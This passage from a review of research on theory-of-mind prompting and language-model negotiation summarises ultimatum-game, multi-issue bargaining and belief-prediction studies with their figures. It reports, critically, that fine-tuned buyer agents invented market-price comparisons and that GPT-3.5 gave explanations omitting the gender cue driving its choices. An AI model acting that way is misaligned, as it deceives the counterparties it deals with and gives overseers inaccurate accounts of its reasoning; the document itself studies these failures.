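They also tested a reflection prompt that resembles the zero-order one. Before deciding, the model had to describe its personality, identify the traits that mattered in the situation and work out how to act consistently with them. The gap shrank in 12 of the 13 models they compared. This is the best evidence here that introspection can bring decisions closer to an assigned character. But the prompt also asked for consistency and reminded the model of its character, so the improvement may not have come from the introspection itself. The prompt didn't involve any reasoning about another player either.

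Later work has found similar gaps outside psychological tests. In *AgentHabit* (2026), researchers asked 14 models how they typically behave in everyday tasks, repeating each question ten times. The models' answers only partly matched what they most often did. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) measures the gap using records of agents at work, without setting up special scenarios.

### The same choice on repeated runs

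Yadav and colleagues ran ten games in every cell but did not report how much the offers varied within each cell. Their claim about consistency therefore doesn't show that theory-of-mind prompts make a model more likely to repeat its choices.

Models' choices can be very repeatable in other economic tasks. *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025) reports correlations above 0.99 between three runs of each set-up, both for the minimum prices that models set in auctions and for the amount of stock they ordered in another task. But correlation measures whether the choices rise and fall together, so it would be 1 even if every price in one run were $5 higher than in another.

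*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a more direct design for the ultimatum game, repeating each set-up 100 times and examining how much the offers varied for the same sum and across sums. Running this test with and without a theory-of-mind prompt would show whether the prompt makes offers steadier. The prompt could make them less steady, because the model would write somewhat different reasoning each time and might base a different offer on it.

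Steadier offers wouldn't necessarily be more humanlike, either, since people in the first ultimatum game experiment offered less when they returned a week later.

### Whether the reasoning produced the decision

A model's stated reasoning can fit its decision without having caused it. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) give an example in which GPT-3.5 had to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman 74% of the time and explained its choices by the candidates' age, skills and character. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the other candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time, and none of its explanations mentioned gender.

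To measure more generally whether a model's explanations match its decisions, researchers changed or removed one piece of information in a question at a time and recorded how much the model's answers shifted. They then checked whether the explanations most often cited the information that had the largest effects. A score of 1 means the citations match the effects perfectly, and 0 means the two are unrelated.

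| Model | Questions designed to reveal social bias | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

With only 30 questions of each type, the uncertainty is too large to rank the models confidently. But the explanations clearly left out some of what had influenced the answers, and a rater who saw only the explanation and the answer couldn't have known what was missing.

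The same method would work for bargaining. Suppose a model acting as proposer writes that the responder will refuse anything below $4, and then offers $4. Researchers could change the written estimate to $2, leave the rest of the prompt alone and have the model choose again. If it still offers $4, the estimate probably didn't determine the offer.

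## Whether negotiating models know what the other side wants

A proposer's estimate of what the responder will accept can improve the offer only if the estimate is roughly accurate and the proposer acts on it. The ultimatum game is a poor test of that accuracy because a responder told only to be fair has no exact minimum to compare the estimate with. Negotiations over several issues are a better test because researchers can assign each side hidden preferences and compare them with what the other side infers.

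### Missing a point of agreement

Suppose a recruiter and a job candidate have to agree on a salary and a start date, and each has a private table of points.

| Option | Candidate's points | Recruiter's points |
|---|---|---|
| High salary | 60 | 0 |
| Middle salary | 30 | 30 |
| Low salary | 0 | 60 |
| Start in May | 40 | 40 |
| Start in June | 20 | 20 |
| Start in July | 0 | 0 |

The two negotiators want opposite things on salary, but both want a May start. If each assumes that the other prefers July, they might compromise on the middle salary and a June start. Each then gets 50 points, when the same salary with a May start would have given each 70. Together they miss 40 of the 140 available points, although the deal would look like a reasonable compromise to anyone reading the conversation.

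A deal is on the Pareto frontier if no other deal would make one side better off without making the other worse off. In this example, only the three deals with a May start are on the frontier. In the ultimatum game, every split of the $10 is on it, so the players have no shared interest to overlook.

### 160 negotiations with hidden preferences

In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models from two families negotiate job offers and supplier contracts. Each negotiation covered five issues with five options each, and the models negotiated each of 40 scenarios four times. The families swapped roles, and the instructions either required honesty about priorities or allowed bluffing.

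In every scenario, both sides wanted the same outcome on one issue and opposite outcomes on another. Two issues mattered more to one side than to the other, so the sides could trade them, and the fifth mattered little to either. Each model saw its own points, which added up to 100, but not its partner's. There were only 3,125 possible packages, so Li and colleagues could calculate the exact frontier.

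The models reached agreement 96.2% of the time, in about six turns on average. But only one in 154 deals (0.7%) was on the frontier, and 76.6% missed the best option on the issue where both sides wanted the same thing. The average deal lost 20.5% of the joint points available. This is the most informative of the three figures, because a deal can narrowly miss the frontier and still be good.

A package picked at random from those acceptable to both sides would have lost 24.1% of the joint points, so bargaining recovered about 15% of that loss. On the shared issue, the models chose the best option 23.4% of the time, compared with 24.8% for random packages. Bluffing explains little of the loss. Deals lost 19.5% of the joint points when the models had to be honest and 21.6% when they could mislead, a difference within the margin of error.

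People also tend to assume conflict where none exists, which psychologists call the incompatibility bias. A prompt that removed this bias from models could therefore make them better negotiators but less humanlike. The study had no human negotiators, so it can't show whether people would have missed the shared issue as often as the models did.

Li and colleagues saved each transcript before asking questions about it, so the questions couldn't influence the bargaining. A single model then read every transcript from both sides' positions under nine conditions, which produced 2,880 sets of answers. Reading as one of the negotiators, it identified the partner's top priority 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It recognized the shared issue as shared only 36.9% of the time. Its stated confidence was almost the same when it was wrong about the top priority (0.520) as when it was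 right (0.537).

The model's estimates of the lowest score the partner would accept were off by 22.9 points on average. Nearly all of them seem to have been too high, since the errors grew almost as much as the estimates (1.09 points and 1.10 points) when the researchers described the partner as senior. In the ultimatum game, a proposer that made this kind of error would look generous, which may have happened when Mistral recommended giving away $9 of $10.

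### Reading one's own preferences into the partner

To find out where the answers came from, Li and colleagues gave the transcripts to an outside reader with its own points table, which matched the partner's true preferences in one version and opposed them in another. The partner's messages and offers were identical in both versions, so a reader that relied on them should have given the same answer each time.

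| What the reader was told | Partner's top priority correct |
|---|---|
| It is one of the negotiators | 51.2% |
| It is an outside reader | 53.8% |
| Outside reader whose preferences match the partner's | 66.6% |
| Outside reader with opposed preferences | 51.6% |
| Partner's messages rewritten to sound assertive | 52.5% |
| Partner's messages rewritten to sound accommodating | 47.2% |
| Partner is senior | 52.8% |
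| Partner is junior | 52.8% |

Given the same evidence about the partner, the reader did 15 points better when preferences matched, so that its own top priority was the right answer, than when they were opposed (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 19.1). This is what would happen if it filled gaps in the evidence with its own preferences, an error that psychologists call egocentric projection. Changing the partner's tone had about a third as large an effect, and changing the partner's seniority had none.

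The reader learned something from the transcripts, since it did much better than guessing even with opposed preferences. Projection can be a sensible guess about a stranger if people tend to want similar things. But in these negotiations the two sides always had different top priorities, so a negotiator that assumed its partner shared its top priority was always wrong. This may be why the reader was no more accurate in a negotiator's position than with opposed preferences.

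In an ultimatum game, a greedy proposer that assumes the responder is like itself might offer too much, while a selfless one might expect to be able to keep more. Zero-order and combined prompts could make this projection worse, because they have the model write down its own desires. Li and colleagues suggest making the model commit to a guess about the partner before it sees its own payoffs, but they did not test this.

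Li and colleagues also asked the reader what the partner believed about the negotiator's priorities. Its answers matched the partner's reported belief 72.5% of the time, even though that belief was correct only 51.2% of the time. They conclude that agents track the conversation better than the mind behind it. But the same model supplied both the partner's belief and the prediction of it after reading the same transcript, so much of the agreement may be the model predicting its own answer.

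### Learning preferences from offers and conversation

A negotiator's offers can reveal a lot about its preferences. In *Evaluating Theory-of-Mind in Large Language Models Through Opponent Modeling*, Kuru, Doğru and colleagues (2025) had software agents conduct 60 negotiations across five subjects, such as buying a car or planning a holiday. They gave eight language models only one side's offers and had them estimate how much each issue and option mattered to that side. They then ranked all possible deals once by the estimated preferences and once by the true ones, and compared the two rankings.

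They also tested two older counting methods. The basic one gives an issue more weight each time a negotiator leaves it unchanged from one offer to the next, on the assumption that negotiators concede last on what they care about most.

Kuru and colleagues conclude that language models generally did better than the counting methods, but their results are more mixed than this suggests. Across the five subjects, the basic counting method's rankings had an average correlation of 0.78 with the true rankings, while the language models' averages ranged from 0.67 to 0.76. The counting method led because of one subject with strongly opposed interests, where it reached 0.90 and GPT-4o only 0.60. In the car negotiations, OpenAI's o4-mini did better, with 0.80 against 0.71. Some language models also estimated the strength of preferences more accurately. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's typical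 error was about 0.17, compared with 0.24 for basic counting.

In the prompt, the researchers told the models that early offers reveal what a negotiator wants and that an issue matters less if the negotiator's offers on it change often. Some of the models' insight therefore came from these hints. The software agents also conceded in fairly regular ways that fit the hints, and people may be harder to read.

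*Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) inferred negotiators' preferences by combining a statistical estimate based on their offers with a language model's reading of what they said. This worked better than using offers alone or asking the model directly. However, the method assumed that everyone spoke sincerely, and negotiators often have reason not to.

Models were much worse at reading negotiations a few years ago. *NegotiationToM* tested them on 395 conversations in which people playing campsite neighbours divided food, water and firewood. The models only read the conversations and did not take part. When told to think step by step, GPT-4 correctly ranked what a speaker wanted 63.3% of the time and what the speaker thought the other person wanted 58.2% of the time. People scored 91.1% on both. GPT-4 got every question about a speaker's wants right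 throughout a conversation in only 17.7% of cases, compared with 75.4% for people. Models often named an item when the speakers had not yet revealed a preference. These results are now mainly of historical interest.

Models may still struggle to track changing beliefs in longer negotiations. *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* (Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez, 2026) tested six models on conversations in which a speaker changed their mind. The models identified the new belief 63.9% of the time but the old one only 27.7%, barely better than guessing among four options. A proposer mostly needs to know what the responder believes now, but telling a bluff from a real change of mind also requires remembering what the responder seemed to believe in earlier rounds.

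### Accurate knowledge without an advantage

In *Mind or Message?*, how accurately negotiators modeled their partners was only weakly related to how good their deals were. When Li and colleagues split the negotiations in half by accuracy, the more accurate half lost 20.0% of the joint points and the less accurate half lost 21.3%. The more accurate half also chose the best option on the shared issue more often (26.7% against 18.8%), but with 154 deals, that gap is only about 1.2 standard errors and could easily be chance.

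This is also only a correlation. The reader answered after the bargaining, and in at least half of the cases a different model had played that side. Its answers may therefore be a poor measure of what the negotiator believed, which would hide a real link. The results come from two model families and one reader, so other models might behave differently.

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, tested the causal question more directly by telling negotiators what the other side wanted. Two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery and warranty. The researchers gave a ranked summary of the other side's priorities to the buyer, the seller, both or neither, and ran 100 negotiations in each condition. They scored each side's result from 0, the worst outcome it could accept, to 1, its ideal.

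| Who was informed | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted raised the buyer's score by 0.069 and lowered the seller's by 0.044. The seller's loss is about 1.7 standard errors and could be chance, but there is no sign of the expected gain. The models had noticed the information, since by the middle of the negotiation more than 70% of the priorities that informed buyers attributed to the seller in their reasoning were correct. Sellers used what they knew to move towards the buyer's wishes, but did not get enough in return on the terms they cared about. The final price also depended much more on the first price named than on how much either side cared about price.

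When both sides were informed, their combined score rose from 1.096 to 1.148, and in a companion experiment informed pairs reached deals closer to the frontier. But the buyer was already doing better than the seller, and the gap between them widened.

Cosentino and colleagues then required both sides to name a concession and a demand before each offer. This did not bring deals closer to the frontier. Among informed pairs, failures to agree rose from 13 to 20 in 100, but this may be noise, because uninformed pairs without this requirement had 13 failures in one experiment and 5 in the other under the same set-up.

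### From recognizing a belief to predicting behaviour

To use a model of its partner, a negotiator must predict what the partner will do. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested this step with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains moldy chips, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The models answered whether Mary knows about the mold, whether she will pay for the chips or report the mold, and whether paying was reasonable. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

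Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, found that Llama 3.1 8B correctly judged what a person knew 99.4% of the time but correctly predicted what that person would do only 28.9% of the time. For example, it said that Mary didn't know about some mold, then predicted that she would report it. The model predicted Mary's behavior as if she had the same information it did, which resembles projection.

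The first score probably overstates what the model understands, because the characters are always unaware and the correct answer is always no. Gu and colleagues found that Llama 3.2 1B scored 91.8% on this question and the larger 3B version only 62.1%, so a model can apparently score well just by tending to answer no. Scores also depend on the testing method. Gu and colleagues measured 88.1% on the first question and 38.5% on the second for the same Llama 3.1 8B.

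Larger models show the gap too, as Gu and colleagues found:

| Model | Is the character aware? | What will they do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

*DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could use a speaker's mental state to predict how a conversation would continue. It gave 14 models a description of the mental state, without the conversation, and asked which of four continuations fitted it. One model, Gemini 3 Pro, largely succeeded, choosing correctly 80% to 87% of the time. GPT-5 chose correctly only 15% to 17% of the time, although it identified mental states from conversations 93% to 95% of the time. The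 task is artificial, since a negotiator would normally have the conversation. GPT-4o also wrote the wrong continuations, and scores below the 25% expected from guessing suggest that something about them attracted the other models. Still, a professional counsellor answered all 20 sample questions correctly, so the task was solvable.

### What this means for prompts

Reminding Llama 3.1 8B of its own earlier answer closed part of the gap. Saxena and colleagues first asked the model whether the character was aware, then included that question and the model's answer in the prompt for the next question. Correct predictions of behaviour rose from 28.9% to 63.2%, which is still only 13 points better than guessing. Adding brief training on a solved example from the same kind of scenario raised the figure to 69.7%.

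A model that gets better at using mental states for one task may not get better at using them for another. When Saxena and colleagues showed Llama a solved example in the prompt, its accuracy at predicting behaviour rose to 66.0%, but its accuracy at judging whether the behaviour was reasonable fell from 26.2% to 14.0%.

Gu and colleagues compared the reminder with more general prompts on larger models. The table shows how often each model predicted behaviour correctly.

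| Prompt | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 49.5% | 58.2% | 67.0% |
| Consider everyone's mental state | 47.3% | 64.5% | 68.9% |
| Think step by step | 62.8% | 57.2% | 77.2% |
| Reminder of the model's own answer | 82.8% | 89.5% | 96.9% |

General advice to consider mental states did little, while stating a specific belief next to the decision helped a lot. This suggests that theory-of-mind prompts may help, since they also make the model write down particular mental states before it acts. But the researchers had picked out the one belief that mattered in each story. A proposer asked for the responder's beliefs, desires and intentions may list many plausible ones and still omit the most useful fact, the lowest offer the responder would accept now. A prompt closer to what the researchers did would ask for that number and repeat it just before the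 proposer chooses an offer.

The reminder also repeated answers that were nearly always right. In *Mind or Message?*, however, the reader was wrong about the partner's top priority almost half the time and apparently overestimated nearly every minimum. Repeating an estimate like that before each offer could make a proposer follow it more closely and still offer too much.

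## Prompting and training compared in richer negotiations

One small language model bargained worse when prompted to use theory-of-mind reasoning, but better after training on examples of such reasoning. Hua, Huang and colleagues at Microsoft Research report both results in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026). They built SocialRL, a system for training agents to negotiate on a principal's behalf. Their model bargained over prices, camping supplies and job terms. Unlike a $10 split, most of these negotiations allow trades that benefit both sides.

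### Infer, act, anticipate

The model was Qwen3-4B, which is very small by current standards, at 4 billion parameters. At each turn, the prompt had it infer what the other side values, choose an action, and predict the other side's response. For example, a job candidate might infer that the recruiter cares mostly about salary, offer to take less pay in return for a better workplace, and predict that the recruiter will accept.

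Hua and colleagues tried this in four games. In Deal-or-No-Deal, two players divide books, hats and balls, which each player privately values at 10 points in total. In CaSiNo, two campers divide food, water and firewood. In Craigslist, a buyer and a seller haggle over the price of one item, and in Job Interview, a worker and a recruiter settle five terms of employment.

GPT-5.2 produced example negotiations for the training. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the small model to imitate only the actions. The other version also taught it to write the inferences and predictions, which Hua and colleagues call theory-of-mind traces. The table shows the average score in each game, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a separate model trained for each game.

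| Game | Untrained | Prompt only | Trained on actions | Trained on theory-of-mind traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal-or-No-Deal | 0.589 | 0.575 | 0.580 | 0.596 |
| CaSiNo | 0.454 | 0.391 | 0.492 | 0.512 |
| Craigslist | 0.295 | 0.225 | 0.445 | 0.552 |
| Job Interview | 0.476 | 0.221 | 0.482 | 0.522 |
| Average | 0.454 | 0.353 | 0.500 | 0.546 |

GPT-5.2 itself averaged 0.567. When one model learned all four games together, the traces still came out ahead, at 0.525 against 0.495.

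More than half of the traces' advantage over ordinary fine-tuning comes from Craigslist, where it was 0.107. In the other three games it averaged 0.025. That is small, since the untrained model's scores on these games had standard deviations of up to 0.032 across repeated evaluations. But the traces did better in all four games under both training schemes, so the advantage is probably real even if some of the individual differences are noise.

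It is less clear that the advantage came from reasoning about the other side. The models trained on traces also learned to write more reasoning at each turn, and Hua and colleagues did not train a comparison model on equally long reasoning about something else, such as the agent's own points.

The prompt alone lowered scores most in Job Interview, where the score fell by more than half. Hua and colleagues point to the model's weak predictions. Before training, it identified the other side's preferences with 62% accuracy but predicted the next action only about 54% of the time. The format may also have lowered scores. Negotiations that time out or break off score zero, so a small model that had trouble fitting its moves into the required steps could score poorly even if it judged the other side correctly. The average scores don't distinguish bad deals from negotiations that ended without one.

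### Why predicting the reply tracked success

Training on the traces raised the accuracy of next-action predictions by about 30 percentage points. Accuracy about preferences rose much less, from 62% to between 63% and 71%. Trained versions of the model that predicted the next action better also negotiated better, while accuracy about preferences had little relation to negotiation results.

This might be because predicting the seller's reply directly helps a buyer decide what to offer. A buyer who knows only that the seller wants a high price still doesn't know whether the seller will take $190 now or hold out for $250. Many models also failed to predict behavior from mental states in the stories about moldy chips.

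The relationship is only a correlation, though, and could have other explanations. Accuracy about preferences changed so little that any link to the results would be hard to detect. A version that had learned more from GPT-5.2's examples might also predict and bargain better without either skill causing the other. Or tougher bargaining might make replies easier to predict, because a buyer who opens with a very low offer can safely expect a refusal.

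The order of the steps is another reason for caution. The model chooses its action before it predicts the reply, so the prediction can't improve the current offer, although it might help on the next turn. A better test would have the model predict the reply to each of several possible offers before choosing which one to make.

### Whose gain the scores measure

SocialRL's scores measure the principal's gain. In Craigslist, they depend on the listing price and on the buyer's private target:

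buyer's score = (listing price − deal price) / (listing price − target)

seller's score = (deal price − target) / (listing price − target)

Both scores range from 0 to 1 and add up to 1 for any deal. If the listing price is $275 and the target is $209, a deal at $242 gives each side 0.5, and each dollar off the price shifts the same amount from the seller's score to the buyer's. So the theory-of-mind traces helped most in the only one of the four games where a better deal for one side is always a worse deal for the other. Some of the gain could come from reaching more agreements, but none of it is evidence of fairness.

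The other three games do use a fairness standard, but only to adjust for difficulty. In Deal-or-No-Deal and CaSiNo, it is the most that a player could get from a division that is both on the Pareto frontier and envy-free, which means that neither player would rather have the other's share. Let m be this amount and z the amount the player actually got, both as fractions of the maximum points. The score is then:

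score = [σ((z − m)/0.2) − σ(−m/0.2)] / [σ((1 − m)/0.2) − σ(−m/0.2)], where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

This is an S-shaped curve that rises fastest around m. If the standard is 6 points out of 10, a player who gets exactly 6 scores 0.54 and a player who gets 8 scores 0.82. The other player's points don't affect this score.

Hua and colleagues also read transcripts to see how training had changed the bargaining. They compared the untrained model with versions trained by ordinary fine-tuning and by reinforcement learning that rewarded the final score. In the Craigslist games, the untrained buyer opened below its own target 3% of the time, compared with 71% after fine-tuning and 78% after reinforcement learning was added. In one negotiation, the listing price was $275 and the buyer's target was $209. The untrained buyer opened at $209 and paid $275, while the trained buyer opened at $150, refused $250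 and paid $190.

Fine-tuning cut the share of messages in which the buyer revealed its target price from 52.7% to 1.0%, while the share citing market prices or comparable items rose from 3.7% to 29.6%. The game gives no information about other prices, so the buyer invented some of these comparisons. Hua and colleagues call this a limitation. Unlike a low opening offer, which is ordinary haggling, an invented market price is a false statement made on the principal's behalf, and the score doesn't penalize it.

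They did not examine the models trained on theory-of-mind traces in this way, so it is unknown whether those models also bargain harder or invent prices. The traces helped most on Craigslist, so the trained models' transcripts from that task would be the most interesting to read.

A higher agreement rate also doesn't mean that an agent serves its principal better. In a separate calendar task, an agent without calendar training scheduled a meeting in 92% of games but got the principal's best available time in only 16%. The agent trained for the task scheduled a meeting in 74% of games and got the best time in 38%.

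### Negotiations in which prompting helped

Prompts had already improved negotiations in earlier work. *Enhancing Common Ground Alignment and Negotiation through Theory of Mind Modeling* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method called MindDial and tested it on CaSiNo. Before each message, the model estimated which deal it expected and which deal the other side expected. It then wrote a reply meant to resolve the difference. Estimating expected deals is a much more specific task than inferring what the other side believes, desires and intends.

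With both estimates, the two players' combined score rose from 33.7 to 35.0 points for GPT-4 and from 29.3 to 32.3 for GPT-3.5. A fine-tuned Llama 2 7B improved the most, from 15.3 to 25.7, mostly because the share of negotiations ending in agreement rose from 24% to 62% and a failed negotiation gave each player only 5 points. When Llama reached a deal, the combined score rose only from 32.8 to 35.3.

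GPT-4 already agreed 94% of the time, so it had more to gain from better deals than from more of them. The share of its negotiations that ended on the Pareto frontier rose from 8% to 20%. All the percentages are multiples of two, which suggests 50 negotiations per condition. If so, the rise was from four deals to ten and could be chance. Qiu and colleagues noticed that GPT-4's bias toward even splits was so strong that each player would often take one package of an item and leave the third unclaimed. Giving the third package to either player would have been less equal, but it would have helped that player without hurting the other.

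Inaccurate estimates could be worse than none. Qiu and colleagues had different models supply the estimates in a cooperative game about finding a mutual friend. GPT-4's estimates had a precision of about 77%, and Llama 2 7B's about 30%. Llama 2 7B succeeded less often with its own estimates than with none, which resembles the failure of SocialRL's prompt.

The largest improvement came from a more elaborate procedure, which Hua, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Game-theoretic LLM*. An agent playing Deal-or-No-Deal starts by treating every possible set of values for the other player as equally likely. It proposes the division that is best for itself among those that could be envy-free, and updates these probabilities after each refusal. The table compares the results of 44 difficult negotiations when neither agent used this procedure and when both did.

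| Model | Agreement | Envy-free | On the Pareto frontier | Combined points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% → 100% | 70% → 98% | 70% → 80% | 11.1 → 12.1 |
| GPT-4o | 64% → 100% | 39% → 100% | 41% → 86% | 7.1 → 12.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 48% → 100% | 27% → 93% | 36% → 91% | 5.7 → 12.3 |

The best possible combined score was 12.5 points. People in the original dataset agreed 68% of the time, reached envy-free divisions 45% of the time and earned a combined 6.6 points. GPT-4o without the workflow was quite close to these results. The workflow made its deals much fairer and more valuable, but also much less like people's.

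The workflow only allows proposals that might be envy-free, so this result doesn't show that modeling the other player makes an agent fair. Hua, Liu and colleagues didn't test an agent that updated its beliefs but could propose anything. The agents' estimates of the other player's values also didn't have to be exact. With Opus, the true values were among the remaining possibilities only 80% of the time, compared with 95% for the other two models, yet Opus earned the most points. Different sets of values often lead to the same best division, so an agent can be wrong about what a hat is worth to the other player and still propose the right split.

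### Who gains when only one side changes

When only one player uses the workflow, its opponent benefits more. Two copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned 5.55 and 5.57 points when neither used it. When only the first speaker used it, that player's score fell to 4.88 and its opponent's rose to 6.57. When only the second speaker used it, that player's score rose slightly to 5.70, while the first speaker's rose to 6.39.

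Hua, Liu and colleagues call Sonnet's situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better without the workflow whatever the other does. Their payoff table lists 5.07 points for the second player when only that player uses the workflow, but their results table lists 5.70, which matches the printed total. With 5.70, the second player does slightly better using the workflow when the first player doesn't, so the situation is not a prisoner's dilemma. Still, in both cases where only one agent used the workflow, the agent without it gained more, much as car buyers gained when Cosentino and colleagues informed only the sellers.

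*Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents* (Hwang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that prompting helped even very small models. Their agents acted out social scenarios, such as two campers who have only one blanket, and a language-model judge rated the conversations. Writing down both sides' mental states before each message raised the goal score on the hardest scenarios from 4.96 to 5.27 out of 10 for a 3B model, and from 5.26 to 5.86 for a 7B model. The 7B model's relationship score, on a scale from −5 to 5, rose much more, from 0.58 to 2.17.

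Training on mental states and messages together raised the goal scores further, to 5.88 and 6.32. Training on messages alone gave 5.23 and 5.70, slightly below the scores from the prompt without training. This fits SocialRL's finding that models learn more from examples that include written mental states.

But these scores average the results of both agents, and both used the same method. Hwang and colleagues also chose their training examples by how well both agents achieved their goals. When they paired the trained 3B agent with an ordinary 32B partner, the average goal score was 5.40, compared with 5.28 for an agent that only had the prompt. But the trained agent's own score was lower, at 3.48 against 3.63, so its partner's score must have been higher, at about 7.3 against 6.9. The trained 7B agent's own score was usually higher than the prompted agent's.

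### Why a prompt helps in one study and hurts in another

Model size can't fully explain the difference, since prompting helped Hwang and colleagues' 3B model and hurt SocialRL's 4B model. The tasks also differ. In an open conversation about a blanket, an agent may need only a rough idea of the other person's feelings to suggest taking turns. Job Interview has about 10,000 possible agreements, and the agent has to turn its guesses about the other side into a specific offer on five issues.

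The measures probably matter as much. Suppose a prompt makes an agent more considerate, and it gives up 2 points while its partner gains 4. A score that averages both sides would rise by 1, while a score for the principal alone would fall by 2. SocialRL's untrained model already tended to give in when it met resistance, and thinking about the other side's wishes may have made it give in sooner. This is a guess, because Hua, Huang and colleagues did not analyse the prompted transcripts for it, but scoring both sides of the same negotiations would be an easy way to check.

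Even a measure based on human judgment can favor one side. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026) used a score for buyers to improve models' bargaining through prompts and fine-tuning. The score combines the buyer's share of the available surplus, how far the price fell from the seller's first offer, and how closely the purchase matched what the buyer wanted. They set the weights by asking people which of two negotiations was better, and the score matched people's choices better than profit alone did.

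They call this score human-aligned, but for a given item it is highest when the seller sells at cost. Suppose a camera costs the seller $300 and the buyer would pay up to $500. Lowering the price from $420 to $360 raises the buyer's share of the $200 surplus from 40% to 70%, and the score rises too. An agent could therefore score as more human-aligned while moving further from an equal split.

### When two agents reason to different depths

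Theory of mind can also fail when one agent's reasoning is a poor fit for the other's. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a simple game for two copies of Llama 3.3 70B. Each player picks A or B, and both earn 5 points if their choices differ and nothing if they match. The paper uses the older numbering of orders, in which a zero-order agent doesn't model the other's mind.

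Suppose both players have just picked A. A zero-order agent assumes its partner will pick A again, so it switches to B. Two zero-order agents both switch every time, so their picks always match and they earn nothing. A first-order agent expects its partner to switch, so it stays with A. Two first-order agents both stay, and they never earn anything either. But if one agent is zero-order and the other first-order, only the zero-order agent switches, and they earn points from then on.

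In the version where players saw only their partner's last choice, pairs whose theory-of-mind orders differed by one earned the maximum of 75 points over 15 rounds, and all other pairs earned zero. For example, a second-order agent did well with a first-order partner but failed with a zero-order one. The same pattern appeared when the agents had to get past each other in a small grid. In the easier layout, pairs one order apart needed about six moves, while the others averaged between 23 and the limit of 30.

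Mu and colleagues then built an agent that tracks which order best predicts its partner's moves and responds accordingly. It earned at least 70 points with every fixed partner. Two copies of the simplest version earned nothing together, but two copies of a version that sometimes tried other predictions earned 68. Matching mattered less when there were three options and the models chose more randomly. Mismatched pairs then earned between 40 and 66 points in the same version of the game, and one well-matched pair earned only 46.

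The players in these games want exactly the same thing, so the results don't carry over directly to bargaining. But negotiators also need to avoid a standoff in which each holds out, expecting the other to give way. Giving the first-order prompt to only one player in Yadav and colleagues' ultimatum games would show whether mismatched reasoning leads to fewer deals.

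## Experiments with people on the other side

Most of the negotiations described so far were between language models. People may respond to an offer differently than models do, so a prompt that works between models could fail with people. Fewer experiments have used human partners, and none of those below had a model play the ultimatum game with a person.

### Business students against GPT-5

The closest experiment is in *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), where business students tried to sell a property to GPT-5. The two sides negotiated only over price, which determined how they split a surplus of $200,000, their total gain from making a deal instead of walking away. This resembles the ultimatum game, except that they could exchange messages for up to six rounds and neither knew the other's limit.

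The researchers randomly assigned each student to negotiate with either ordinary GPT-5 or GPT-5 following a private two-step routine before every message. In this routine, the model first summarized the offers so far and estimated the student's priorities and limits, then planned its next move.

GPT-5 captured $116,279 of the surplus on average without the routine and $124,824 with it, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.21). The reported spread of results implies a standard error of about $9,000, so the routine's true effect could plausibly range from a loss of $9,000 to a gain of $26,000. The comparison includes only completed deals, of which there were 68, so we can't tell from it whether either version made more students walk away.

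Even a clear gain wouldn't have been evidence of fairness, because the students' share was further from an equal split against GPT-5 with the routine (37.6%) than against ordinary GPT-5 (41.9%). The gain also couldn't have been attributed to theory of mind alone, since the planning step includes instructions to open ambitiously and secure as much value as possible.

GPT-5 may have had too little room to improve. When two copies of a model negotiated a job offer, the routine raised Claude Opus 4.5's result from 80.0% of the maximum joint surplus to 90.3%, but GPT-5's only from 96.0% to 97.0%. Pairs of students averaged 87.4%, so the routine moved Opus closer to the human result and GPT-5 slightly further from it. On its own, the step that estimates the partner's priorities significantly helped three of 12 models, while the full routine helped six. Opus improved significantly only with the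 planning step.

In a second experiment with people, students negotiated several terms of a job with GPT-5. In the 40 deals that Zhu and colleagues analysed, the students captured 53.8% of the surplus, not significantly different from half. The students had just received coaching on this type of negotiation. They all faced the version with the routine, so the experiment can't show whether the routine made a difference.

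### Persuasion without finding out what people want

GPT-5 could get a good price without understanding the students. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) designed a game that is very hard to win without learning what the other player knows and wants. A persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal raises, lowers or doesn't affect three things, such as the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine of these facts, but the target is missing four.

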